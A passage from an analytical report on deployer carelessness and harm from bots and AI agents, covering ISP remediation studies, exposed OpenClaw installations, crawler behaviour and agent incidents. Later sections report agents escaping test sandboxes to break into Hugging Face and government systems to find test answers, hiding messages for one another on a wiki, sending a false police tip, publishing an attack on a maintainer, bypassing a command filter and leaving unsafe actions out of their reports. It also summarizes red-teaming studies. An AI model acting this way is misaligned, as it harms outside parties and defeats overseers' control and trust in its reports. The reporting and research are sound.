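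The repairs lasted and almost eliminated one of the attackers' best tools, but they didn't end reflection attacks. Attackers switched to another tool, and Collier and colleagues recorded steady growth in attacks in 2017 and 2018, mostly through office directory servers. The 87,000 remaining time servers were also far more than an attack normally uses.

### Warnings to individual owners

Where no ISP or manufacturer will make the repair, someone has to warn the owners. Researchers have tested such warnings in controlled trials, which give much clearer evidence of cause and effect than the takedown studies do.

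Emailed warnings often fail because nobody reads them. For *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), researchers sent 35,832 reports about vulnerable websites and compared the results with a control group. Only 5.8% of the reports reached someone. About 40% of the owners who read a report fixed the problem, or around 2% of all reports sent. The campaign had a statistically significant but marginal effect, and 74.5% of the websites were still vulnerable after a month. In *Didn't You Hear Me?*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues similarly summarize the early trials as helping a significant fraction of operators but leaving the vast majority of systems unfixed.

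The content of a warning matters more when the problem could harm the owner. Maass, Stöver and colleagues ran a randomized trial in 2021 on 4,754 websites with a privacy fault that exposed their owners to legal liability. When legal researchers sent a letter that described the fault as a legal problem, 76% of owners fixed it. When computer scientists sent an email that described it as a privacy problem, 34% did. In the control group, which got no warning, 9% did. The letter and the email also differed in sender and form, so fear of the law does not explain the whole gap.

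An ISP can go further and quarantine a customer by restricting the connection so that the customer sees a page about the infection and how to remove it. The customer is unlikely to miss the message. The restriction also inconveniences the customer, whereas the infection had mostly harmed other people.

*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) tested quarantine on Mirai infections at a medium-sized ISP, and included a randomized trial with 220 customers. Among quarantined customers, 92% of infections were gone within 14 days. More than half of the infections in the control group also disappeared, so quarantine accounts for only part of the 92%. Emailing customers worked no better than sending nothing. Only about 5% of the customers who had cleaned up were reinfected in the next five months.

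Most customers removed the infection even when they could easily ignore the quarantine. An earlier study by Çetin, Altena and colleagues followed 1,208 quarantined customers, who could release themselves the first two times they were quarantined. About two-thirds used this option, yet 71% removed the infection during their first quarantine.

Quarantine's advantage over email was smaller for open servers. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (2019) examined 1,688 ISP customers whose machines attackers could use for reflection attacks. Of the quarantined customers, 87% fixed the problem, compared with 76% of those who got only an email and more than half of those who heard nothing. Many of these servers were visible for only a short time, which explains part of the high rate in the last group.

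Quarantine works, but only if the ISP is willing to pay for it. In the late 2000s, most ISPs acted only against the most aggressive bots.

### Why some gains lasted

The studies of removal and repair measured different things, which makes the repairs look better than they may have been.

| Action | What attackers needed in order to recover | What researchers counted | How long the gain lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
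| McColo shutdown | New control servers | Spam | About 4 months |
| Port blocking | Another route for the same bots | Spam | About a month in various cases |
| Booter seizures | New domain names or new booters | Attacks | From nothing to 10 weeks |
| Time-server repairs | Another kind of server | Vulnerable servers | Still improving after 6 months |
| Customer quarantine | Other infected devices | Infected customers | At least 5 months for most |

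Harm fell only briefly, but the number of vulnerable machines stayed lower. A repaired time server usually stays repaired, but an attacker can use a different server. Nobody measured whether quarantining customers at one ISP reduced the total number of attacks, but it probably made little difference because so many other infected devices were available.

Harm most likely returned because the operators could easily replace what they had lost. A booter needed a new domain name, and a spammer needed another host willing to accept it. A marketplace was harder to replace because customers had to find the sellers again. Its loss had the longest effect of any action against booters. But these events differed in many other ways, and there are too few of them to separate the causes.

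Repairs spread fastest when one organization could fix many machines. An ISP could protect hundreds of time servers with one filter, whereas each website owner had to act on an email. This advantage disappears if the organization doesn't want to act, as with the nine networks that left most of their servers vulnerable.

There is better evidence that careless owners act when they face consequences, because some of it comes from randomized trials. Customers whose devices were infected with the Mirai malware cleaned them up when they lost normal internet access, while those who got an email did no more than those who got nothing. This cleanup required little expertise, since restarting a device removes Mirai from its memory. Website owners who received a legal letter fixed their sites more often than those who received a technical email.

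The number of AI agents repaired is a fair guide to the harm prevented if the harm is accidental, as when price-checking agents overload websites. But if attackers are hijacking agents to send spam, the number repaired could rise for months without reducing the spam.

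## Measurements of agents and crawlers in use

Researchers could count the machines that sent spam or took part in attacks. Most counts of AI agents so far are less direct. They cover how many agents strangers can reach over the internet, how many people own them, how much traffic AI companies send to websites, and what tools the agents have.

### Exposed installations of OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free AI agent that people run on their own computers or rented servers and instruct through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can read files, run commands and use its owner's accounts. The developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025, and by late April 2026 it had more than 3 million monthly users, according to *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026). Owners manage it through a web page called the control panel. An installation is exposed if anyone on the internet can reach that page.

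Security companies look for exposed panels by scanning the whole internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the number of exposed panels rose from around 1,000 to 21,639 in under a week, up to 31 January 2026. SecurityScorecard found panels at 28,663 internet addresses in a study that SiliconANGLE (2026) covered on 9 February. According to Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*, attackers could have taken full control of 12,812 of the installations.

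Later figures come from several sources. *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) reports a second count from SecurityScorecard. Claw Times repeats a number that an executive of the security company Cato Networks looked up during an interview. CyberDesserts (2026) searched Censys's data itself for *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*. ThaiCERT's *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft* reports a range from the security company Cyera. The latest figure is from *Companies are building with AI* (Sabin, 2026).

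| Date in 2026 | Exposed installations | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys |
| 9 February | 40,214, at 28,663 addresses | SecurityScorecard |
| 12 February | More than 135,000 | SecurityScorecard |
| Late March | About 500,000 | Cato Networks executive, using Censys |
| 31 March | 63,070 | CyberDesserts, using Censys |
| After 23 April | 65,000 to 180,000 | Cyera |
| July | More than 54,000 | Censys |

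Some of the differences between counts reflect real growth, but the counting method matters at least as much. SecurityScorecard first searched for the title of the control panel's web page and found 24,034 installations. It then searched for the panel's icon and had found 40,214 by the end of the study, of which 23,505 showed an active panel. Several installations can also share an address, so a count of addresses is lower.

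The two figures from late March both come from Censys's data, but one is eight times the other. CyberDesserts published its query, which counted only machines that Censys had identified as OpenClaw and had scanned since 30 March. A broader query could also count machines that had gone offline or that ran something else, which is a more likely explanation for the gap than an 87% fall within days.

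The figures based on Censys's data rose from January to March and then fell slightly by July, so exposure has probably been fairly stable since the spring. CyberDesserts infers that exposure halved in six weeks, but it compares its count of 63,070 with SecurityScorecard's 135,000, and those counts come from two companies with separate scanners. Even one company's totals can change with its method. In a preview of its annual report, Censys (2026) counted 294,000 addresses running 43 AI tools, while the final report had 268,000 systems running 44.

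About half of the installations that CyberDesserts counted ran on servers rented from Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Exposure is therefore concentrated among a few hosting companies, as spam sources were among a few ISPs. Censys had already seen a cluster on Alibaba's servers in January, but suspected that the cluster partly reflected which installations a scan can detect.

### Who is at risk from an exposed agent

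An exposed agent endangers its owner first. MITRE (2026), a US research organization, describes a researcher who found hundreds of exposed OpenClaw panels in January. The researcher could read the passwords and keys for connected applications, and could type requests into an agent's chat window to take over the software environment where it ran. Techzine adds that an intruder could send messages in the owner's name, which would extend the harm to other people.

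Censys found, however, that most exposed installations still required a secret token before a visitor could do anything. SecurityScorecard linked 549 of the exposed installations it found, fewer than 2%, to earlier breaches, but such a link doesn't show that OpenClaw caused the breach. The OECD's *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* does classify the episode as an incident and not just a hazard, because attackers reportedly stole passwords and spread malware.

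An open resolver harms strangers without its owner noticing. The owner of an exposed agent can lose passwords, files and money, and so has a much stronger reason to fix the problem. In Varian's terms, *v*ᵢ is well above zero. But protecting an agent from intruders is different from limiting what it does to others. An owner could lock the control panel perfectly and still let the agent send thousands of unwanted emails, and a scan would classify that owner as careful.

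### Careless owners or unsafe software

Sources disagree on whether OpenClaw is exposed to the internet by default. Censys writes that OpenClaw accepts connections only from the owner's machine by default, and that its documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for remote access. Li and colleagues also describe a local default, and attribute exposure to configuration errors, cloud hosting and owners' deliberate choices. But Techzine reports that SecurityScorecard found that OpenClaw listens on every network connection by default, including the public internet. The default may have varied between versions or installation methods.

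Censys's account implies that tens of thousands of owners departed from the safe setup, while SecurityScorecard's implies that many of them kept the default settings. If SecurityScorecard is right, the project could have protected those owners by changing one default. That would make OpenClaw's developers the least-cost avoider, like the camera makers that shipped weak passwords.

The software also had many flaws that no setting would have fixed. Researchers filed 470 security advisories against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts them by the part of the software at fault.

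The largest group, 121 advisories, concerned the gateway, which checks who is connecting and passes messages between the other parts. Another 119 concerned the connections to messaging apps. OpenClaw had 15 such connections, and each checked separately who was allowed to give the agent orders. Many of these checks relied on details that a sender could change, so a stranger could pose as the owner.

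Another 77 advisories concerned the filter that decides which commands the agent may run. The filter checked a command's text, and an attacker could get past it by splitting the command across lines or abbreviating part of it. Each fix closed one loophole, but Suwansathit and colleagues argue that the underlying problem was a design that scattered security checks across many places instead of enforcing one policy.

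Owners could have reduced the damage by giving the agent less access, but they could not have repaired the gateway. Their care mattered more for the sandbox, a sealed-off environment that limits what a misbehaving agent can reach. OpenClaw did not enforce this isolation itself, so the sandbox's strength depended entirely on how the owner had configured other software. An expert might have configured it well, but OpenClaw appealed to people without technical training.

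The number of advisories also reflects how many people were looking for flaws. OpenClaw became one of the most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks, and advisories increased as more researchers examined it. The software has since improved. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that an outside review in September confirmed 24 flaws, none critical, and that the developers fixed all those that needed action.

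Such fixes help only if owners install them. SecurityScorecard found that most exposed installations ran versions older than a security update from 29 January, but that update was only 11 days old when the count came out. The evidence on upkeep is better for n8n, a tool that connects AI models to other software and stores the passwords for doing so. Hinton (2026) reports in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* that Censys found 113,926 exposed n8n servers and could read the software version on 89% of them. Of those, 76% had at least one critical flaw, and the median server was about four months out of date.

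Poor upkeep is the norm in this group rather than limited to a few careless deployers. However, the group does not represent all deployers, because it includes only those who had already made a server publicly accessible.

Carelessness also changes with circumstances. Hinton cites Censys's figures for owners of servers running Cleo, a file-transfer product, who upgraded a median of 1.9% of them a month until late October 2024. The rate jumped to 38.4% after news of a critical flaw, and 63% had upgraded by January, once attackers were exploiting it. Most owners were slow but responsive, but a small group did nothing even then, and use of the oldest versions barely declined.

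### The people behind the agents

The figures that Reid and colleagues cite for Moltbook, the social network for agents, give an average of 88 agents per owner. An average doesn't show how unequal ownership was. It would be the same if every owner had registered 88 agents, or if one had registered a third of all agents and the others averaged fewer than 60 each. Even a full list of owners would not show who caused trouble, because accounts that never post don't bother anyone. Measuring the concentration of spam would require the number of unwanted posts per owner.

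The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that monitors internet abuse, has come closer to counting harm to others. Its *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) describes a scan for 15 programs that use AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in other people's systems. The scan found about 4,200 exposed installations on 23 November. One program, ARTEX, accounted for around 70% of the total on most days.

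Shadowserver also runs decoy servers, which recorded more than 10,000 events between 9 and 23 November from just over 80 addresses running these attack programs. The number of addresses was about 2% of the number of exposed installations. This might suggest that a few installations do most of the attacking, though the decoys cover only a small part of the internet and an attacker can send traffic from an address other than the one where the program runs.

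These figures are also weak evidence about carelessness, because people install attack programs on purpose, some to break into systems and others to test them with permission. A careless owner of an ordinary agent would not appear in the scan.

### Which crawlers obey the rules

Website owners have a longer record of automated visitors. A crawler collects pages from websites, for example to build a search index or train an AI model. Many crawlers are too simple to count as agents, but they burden strangers in the same way as the shopkeeper's price-checking agent. A site's owner can use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that crawlers may read and to request a wait between visits, but compliance is voluntary.

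Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested compliance with robots.txt files at Duke University. They posted four versions of the file on one busy site for two weeks each. The first allowed nearly everything, the second specified a 30-second delay between visits, the third limited most bots to one section, and the fourth disallowed the whole site for most bots.

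| Type of bot | Waited 30 seconds | Kept to the permitted section | Stayed away |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| AI training-data crawlers | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| Ordinary search crawlers | 78% | 37% | 19% |
| Headless browsers | 4% | 28% | 1% |

The percentages are shares of visits, or of the gaps between visits. Some bots complied by accident, because they visited so rarely that the gaps were long anyway. Headless browsers, which run without a visible window and are a common tool for collecting data in bulk, complied least. Their operators usually don't identify themselves.

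They were not the busiest, however. On the 36 sites that Kim and colleagues monitored for 40 days, YisouSpider, from a Chinese search engine, and Apple's Applebot together made about three-quarters of the visits by recognizable bots. Each made about 16% of all visits, while the most common headless browser made only 1.1%.

A large company's crawler can also combine heavy traffic with poor compliance. Apple promises that its crawler, Applebot, will respect robots.txt, but only 4% of Applebot's visits complied when the file banned it. Amazon's crawler and Anthropic's ClaudeBot complied fully with the same ban.

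The ranking depends on whether one counts visits or data downloaded. YisouSpider and Applebot made almost the same number of visits, but YisouSpider downloaded 8.23 gigabytes and Applebot 0.21. YisouSpider accounted for about half of the data that recognizable bots downloaded.

Requests for rarely read pages can also burden a site more than requests for popular ones. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, keeps copies of popular pages on servers around the world, but requests for obscure pages go through to its main data centers. According to *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026), Wikimedia reports that AI crawlers tend to request these obscure pages.

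Bot names are not fully reliable either. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek to Target Credentials* describes programs that pretend to be AI companies' crawlers while they search websites for leaked passwords. Kim and colleagues also attribute some rule-breaking under the names of usually obedient bots to impostors. In their data, 58% of visits came from software with no recognizable bot name. These visitors included ordinary people as well as disguised bots, so obscure operators could account for a much larger share of the load than the rankings suggest.

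### Pages fetched to answer a question

An AI assistant with web search may download pages while it answers a user. Chen and colleagues cite Cloudflare figures showing that such downloads grew more than 15-fold during 2025. The researchers set up their own websites, asked assistants about pages on them, and recorded every request from September to November 2026. Each page had a unique address, so they could tell which company had sent a request even if the software hid its identity.

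| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical requests per question | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Seen reading robots.txt | No | Yes | No |
| Requests when the server reported an internal error | 3–8 | 1 | 5–7 |
| Requests when the page was missing or forbidden | 1 | 1 | 4–14 |

An overloaded server can specify how long visitors should wait before retrying. Chen and colleagues set their servers to specify ten seconds, and none of the three services waited and then retried. OpenAI's software retried too early in one test and not at all in the other. Anthropic's stopped after one request, which avoids adding load to the server but leaves the user without an answer. xAI's sent its usual overlapping requests. When a page redirected visitors in an endless loop, xAI's software made 57 to 77 requests.

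The shopkeeper's agent failed in much the same way when it kept retrying an overloaded server. But here the company that runs the assistant chose the behavior, and the user has no say in it. xAI's service makes about six requests per question, however careful the user is.

All three companies also limit the load by storing pages and reusing them to answer other users, so a thousand questions about one article may lead to only a few downloads. OpenAI's software fetched a fresh copy after about 30 minutes, while the other two companies kept their copies for up to a day or more.

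One company's decision can change the behavior of millions of users' assistants at once. In early 2025, Kim and colleagues saw OpenAI's page-fetching software request only robots.txt from a site that had banned it. In late 2026, Chen and colleagues never saw it request that file. OpenAI now says robots.txt rules may not apply when a person asks for the page.

xAI's requests carried the names of ordinary Mac browsers and came from more than a thousand networks. In a website's records they would look like many unrelated visitors and not like one large company. The hidden part of web traffic is therefore not just the work of obscure operators.

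Most of the attributable load comes from large companies, and their size explains much of it. Their choices also matter, as the difference between one request per question and six shows. But most users of AI assistants play no part in those choices, so this is evidence more about careless suppliers than about careless deployers.

### What agents are able to do

An agent that can only read web pages can overload a server but can't send a fraudulent payment. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein separated tools that read information or help an agent reason from action tools, which change something, for example by editing a file, sending an email or moving money.

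Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. Much of the increase came from general tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. The number of published packages that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. However, most tools served software development, and Stein rated most action tools as supporting medium-stakes work.

Registered companies such as Stripe and Google published fewer than 5% of the tools, but their packages had 45 million of the 78 million downloads. If a popular tool has an unsafe default, many agents inherit it, however careful their deployers are.

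Stein measured downloads, not use, and had download data for only about a fifth of the packages. A developer who installs a tool on a new machine every day counts many times, and a company that keeps its own copy may not count at all. The census contains no information on harm, but it matters here because a deployer whose agents can send money may cause more harm than one whose agents only read, even if both are equally careful.

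### The missing harm rate

None of these studies compared the harm done by careless and careful deployments, so none provides the relative harm rate *r*. They give rough values for *f*, the fraction of deployments that are careless, but these vary greatly depending on how "careless" is defined.

Suppose an owner counts as careless if their control panel is exposed. CyberDesserts found 63,070 exposed installations, equal to about 2% of OpenClaw's 3 million monthly users, although users and installations are not quite the same thing. As in the earlier example of 2% of deployments, *r* would have to be about 49 for the exposed group to cause half of the harm.

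An owner could also be called careless if their agent can act without asking permission. Li and colleagues cite a Microsoft assessment that most OpenClaw users choose "allow always" for convenience. If 60% of users did so and their agents were ten times as harmful as the rest, those agents would cause 94% of the harm, but their careless owners would be a majority of users.

Professional deployers seem stricter. Stein cites a survey of 306 people who build or run agents, 68% of whom typically allowed at most ten steps before a human stepped in. The survey and Microsoft's assessment cover different groups and precautions, and neither links precautions to harm.

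Making that link would require matching suppliers' records of each deployer's settings with recipients' records of harm, which is difficult because of the same tracing problem that hampers liability.

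## Agent incidents and experiments

Without matched records of that kind, most evidence about harm from agents comes from individual incidents and experiments. Incidents can't provide a harm rate, but investigators often find out what the deployer did beforehand. Experimenters can change one precaution at a time.

### Agents that individuals ran

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular code library for drawing charts. Shambaugh had rejected a minor speed improvement the agent submitted, and the agent replied with a link to the post, which accused him of prejudice (Willison 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*).

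The deployer came forward anonymously several days later, and Shambaugh published their account on his blog, The Shamblog, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The deployer had set the agent up to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and described the project as a social experiment. They mostly sent it messages of five to ten words. When it reported a comment on its work, they usually told it to respond without asking them. They said they had not read the post before it went up. When criticism arrived, they told the agent to act more professionally, then left it running for six days.

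The agent's instructions called it a "scientific programming God" and told it not to back down when it was right. They also told it not to be an asshole. Shambaugh found no sign of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

The deployer ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, so it couldn't leak the deployer's personal data, but skipped the precautions that would have protected Shambaugh. Varian's model predicts this behavior from someone who gains almost nothing from other people's safety. The deployer also switched between several companies' models, so no single supplier could see everything the agent was doing.

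All this depends on an anonymous account that nobody has verified. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted alone, partly because it was active for 59 hours without a break and wrote long posts faster than a person could. He estimates a 20% chance that the deployer ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. If the deployer ordered the attack, the cause was malice rather than carelessness.

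The second case is even less clear. In May 2026 Adam Williamson, a tester for the Linux distribution Fedora, reported odd activity on a contributor's account to a Fedora Project mailing list. What looked like an AI agent had assigned dozens of bug reports to the account, closed others with AI-written explanations, and submitted faulty fixes. It answered a maintainer's objections at such length that the maintainer gave in and accepted one of the fixes. According to It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc*, bad code got into Anaconda, Fedora's installer.

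The people harmed were mostly maintainers, who lost time reviewing the fixes and then checking everything else the account had touched. The missing precaution was human review. Williamson advised that a knowledgeable person should check any bug status change or confident recommendation before the system made it.

The contributor replied that someone had stolen his login details and that the agent wasn't his. Williamson couldn't tell whether this was true, whether the contributor had run the agent all along, or whether an attacker was still writing from his account. He found nothing "outright *malicious*" in the agent's work. But one of the installer's developers pointed out that an attacker who wanted to plant harmful code might begin this way, by gaining trust with harmless contributions. So even after the maintainers reviewed the account's history, nobody could classify the deployer as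 careless, malicious or hijacked.

### Agents that AI companies ran

The most serious accident on record happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing how well several models, including a powerful unreleased research model, could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organizations, to look for answers to the test.

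The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained login details for its internal messaging system and a limited amount of private data. They copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also took control of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company. None of these organizations was involved in the test.

OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards for the test to see what the models could do. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related outage in early July never learned the significance of this. They repaired the affected system and the tests resumed. Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed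 with one another during the incident.

Nobody at OpenAI noticed the intrusion while it was happening. Fortune (2026) reports that it peaked between 11 and 13 July and that Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected the alarm to the intrusion a day later.

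In June another OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and reached both public and non-public files, according to Coker (2026) in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reports that three other government systems may have been compromised. The prime minister called the direct effects minor, according to Information Age (2026) in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The clearest lapse was OpenAI's delay in telling the victim. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, describes officials as furious that OpenAI took months to disclose the breach.

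Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic (2026) explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic blamed both the setup and the models, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

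In October Anthropic reported more unintended actions on real websites, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In most cases the agent worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police website marked the tip as spam, so the harm was slight, but the police objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which it could have done earlier.

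Meta and Google have confirmed similar events. CNN (2026) reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that one of Meta's models had entered a company's systems. The Indian Express (2026) reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* that Google's model had done the same to three companies.

### A deliberate attack

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes a group that used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each attack. Anthropic noticed the activity in September, then closed the group's accounts and warned the victims.

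The harm was the deployer's goal, not the result of a missing precaution. The group was skilled, and more care on its part would have made the attacks more harmful. The precautions that mattered were those of Anthropic, as the supplier, and of the organizations under attack.

### Whether care belongs to a company or a deployment

The incidents at the AI companies fit poorly with the idea that a careless few do most of the harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have security teams and understand their models better than any hobbyist. If expertise and money made a deployer careful, these four would be among the most careful. Yet OpenAI's agents did far more damage at Hugging Face than the two individuals' agents did with a hurtful blog post and some bad bug fixes.

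One reply is that care should be judged for each deployment rather than for a company as a whole. OpenAI deliberately reduced safeguards for the July test but keeps them in place for its public products. Anthropic's testers wrongly believed that they had isolated their models. A misconfigured test is a careless deployment even if the company protects everything else it runs well.

This reply is circular if a run counts as careless just because it did harm. The lapse has to be one that someone could have identified beforehand. The Hugging Face incident meets this standard, since OpenAI had chosen the weaker safeguards and its staff had seen the warning signs in May. Anthropic's four intrusions probably meet it too, because checking the connection before the tests should have revealed the mistake, whatever the models went on to do. The false tip is harder to judge, since few people would have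 thought to guard against an agent writing to a murder squad.

Accepting the reply also changes the original claim. The careless minority becomes a minority of *runs*, spread across hobbyists and leading companies, and *f* becomes the fraction of runs that lack basic precautions. Nobody can identify those runs from the deployer alone, because the same company can run a well-guarded product and a badly guarded test at the same time.

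The damage from a careless run also depends on what the model can do. A hobbyist who took as little care as OpenAI did in July, but with a much weaker model, could not have broken into Hugging Face. This gap in capability may not last, because OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon. Some harm also requires little capability. Claude Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's small models, and it was several months old when it wrote to the police.

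### Which incidents become public

A list of known incidents reflects who reports them as much as who causes them. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its own agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Large AI companies keep logs, employ people to read them, and face questions from journalists and governments. A hobbyist whose agent pesters a stranger may never learn that it happened, and has no reason to publish a report.

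| Incident | When it happened | Who brought it to light | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the matplotlib maintainer | February 2026 | The person attacked | Within days |
| Fedora bug reports | April and May 2026 | A Fedora tester | Late May |
| Messages on a German wiki | By June 2026 | Outside researchers | September |
| Medicare portal | June 2026 | The Australian government, after OpenAI told it | September |
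| Hugging Face | July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | July |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July 2026 | Anthropic | October |

Both agents run by individuals became known because they had bothered someone with unusual expertise. Shambaugh could read the agent's records on GitHub and publish what he found on his blog. Williamson reviewed everything the contributor's account had done in the bug tracker since the start of the year. A shop whose server slows down under a stranger's price checks would probably not investigate or publish anything.

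Differences in how often incidents become public could greatly distort the record. Suppose that AI companies' own agents cause 30 incidents a year and two-thirds become public, while everyone else's agents cause 2,000 and 1% become public. The public record would then contain 20 incidents of each kind, even though the companies' agents caused only 1.5% of the total. These numbers are invented, and nobody has real ones.

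AI companies don't disclose everything either. The German wiki in the table is DseWiki, where OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages for one another. Fortune (2026) reports that when the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, an agent posted directions to a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected to OpenAI looked at the site. The outside researchers who reconstructed these events took it as a sign that OpenAI had found out and shut the agents down. OpenAI apparently decided not to tell the public.

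The true number of incidents at AI companies is also higher than the published number, though probably by a smaller factor. The published record is good evidence that expert deployers can do serious harm, but it is nearly useless for estimating their share of all harm.

### Ordinary errors that lead to harm

Experiments avoid the reporting problem because the researchers see every run. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple requests, such as summarizing a file or analyzing the data at a web address, and then simulated an everyday fault, like a locked file or a missing page. The tests involved no attacker and no trick instructions.

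Of 2,000 runs with a fault, 1,297 (65%) included at least one unsafe action of medium or high severity. The agents searched private files, switched off security checks, guessed at hidden web addresses and wrote to strangers for help. In 406 successful runs without a fault, the researchers recorded only one action that serious. An AI model graded the runs, and its labels for the type of behavior matched those of human experts 96.5% of the time.

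About half of the unsafe actions did not appear in the agent's final report, so even a deployer who reads every report carefully would miss many of them.

One simulated fault was the shopkeeper's problem, in which a server replies that it is getting too many requests. Jha and colleagues tested four agent programs, all running on the model GPT-5. The table shows how many times each program did something that could burden or bother outsiders.

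| Agent program | Tried to get around a rate limit (18 runs) | Probed websites for a missing page (120 runs) | Contacted strangers about a missing page, or prepared to (120 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 2 | 18 | 40 |
| Claw Code | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Magentic-One | 14 | 49 | 8 |
| HAL Generalist Agent | 17 | 83 | 65 |

No emails were actually sent, because the researchers had supplied a mail tool that only simulated sending. But the differences between the four programs are large given that they share a model, and none was the safest in every respect. Codex stayed within the rate limit in most runs, but it made false or unsupported claims about the missing page 80 times in 120 runs, compared with five times for the other three combined.

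A deployer chooses the agent program, but few deployers could know about these differences, and the program's makers are much better placed to fix them. Deployers have more control over how hard an agent tries. In a small pilot with Claude Opus 4.8, Jha and colleagues ran some tasks in a mode that keeps the agent working until it reaches its goal. Medium- and high-severity actions rose from 39 to 52, with 40 runs in each condition. OpenAI also lists persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the causes of the Hugging Face intrusion.

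The obvious precaution is to stop an agent that has taken far more steps than the task should need. In a preliminary estimate, Jha and colleagues found that this would prevent unsafe behavior only by greatly reducing the number of tasks the agent finishes. The deployer would bear that loss, while outsiders would get part of the benefit.

### Loose permissions in a sealed laboratory

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) deployed six OpenClaw agents roughly as an incautious hobbyist might. The agents had email accounts, a chat server and unrestricted use of the command line on their own virtual machines, and they could rewrite their own operating instructions. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave.

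The study describes eleven cases in which attempts to make agents misbehave succeeded. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, used up computing resources in endless loops, and passed unsafe practices and libelous claims on to other agents. One agent disabled its own email program to protect a secret without properly checking that the secret was gone. Other attempts failed. For example, one agent refused to help forge an email, and another attempt at manipulation also failed.

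Shapira and colleagues looked for things that can go wrong, and one example is enough to show that something can. They didn't run a second set of agents with tighter permissions, so we can't tell from the study how many of the eleven failures a careful deployer would have avoided. People also prompted most of the agents' actions, so the results are a poor guide to what such agents do when left alone.

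The study illustrates how a deployer can be careful in some ways and careless in others. The researchers gave the agents almost no internal limits, but kept the agents on isolated machines and a private chat server, away from the public. The matplotlib agent's deployer also used an isolated machine, but let the agent publish anything. In a survey that covered only whether agents ran in isolation, the two deployments would have looked equally careful.

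### Teams in which nobody takes responsibility

Many deployers now split work among several agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team behaves as safely as one agent running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to either put more patients' lives at risk or exceed the budget.

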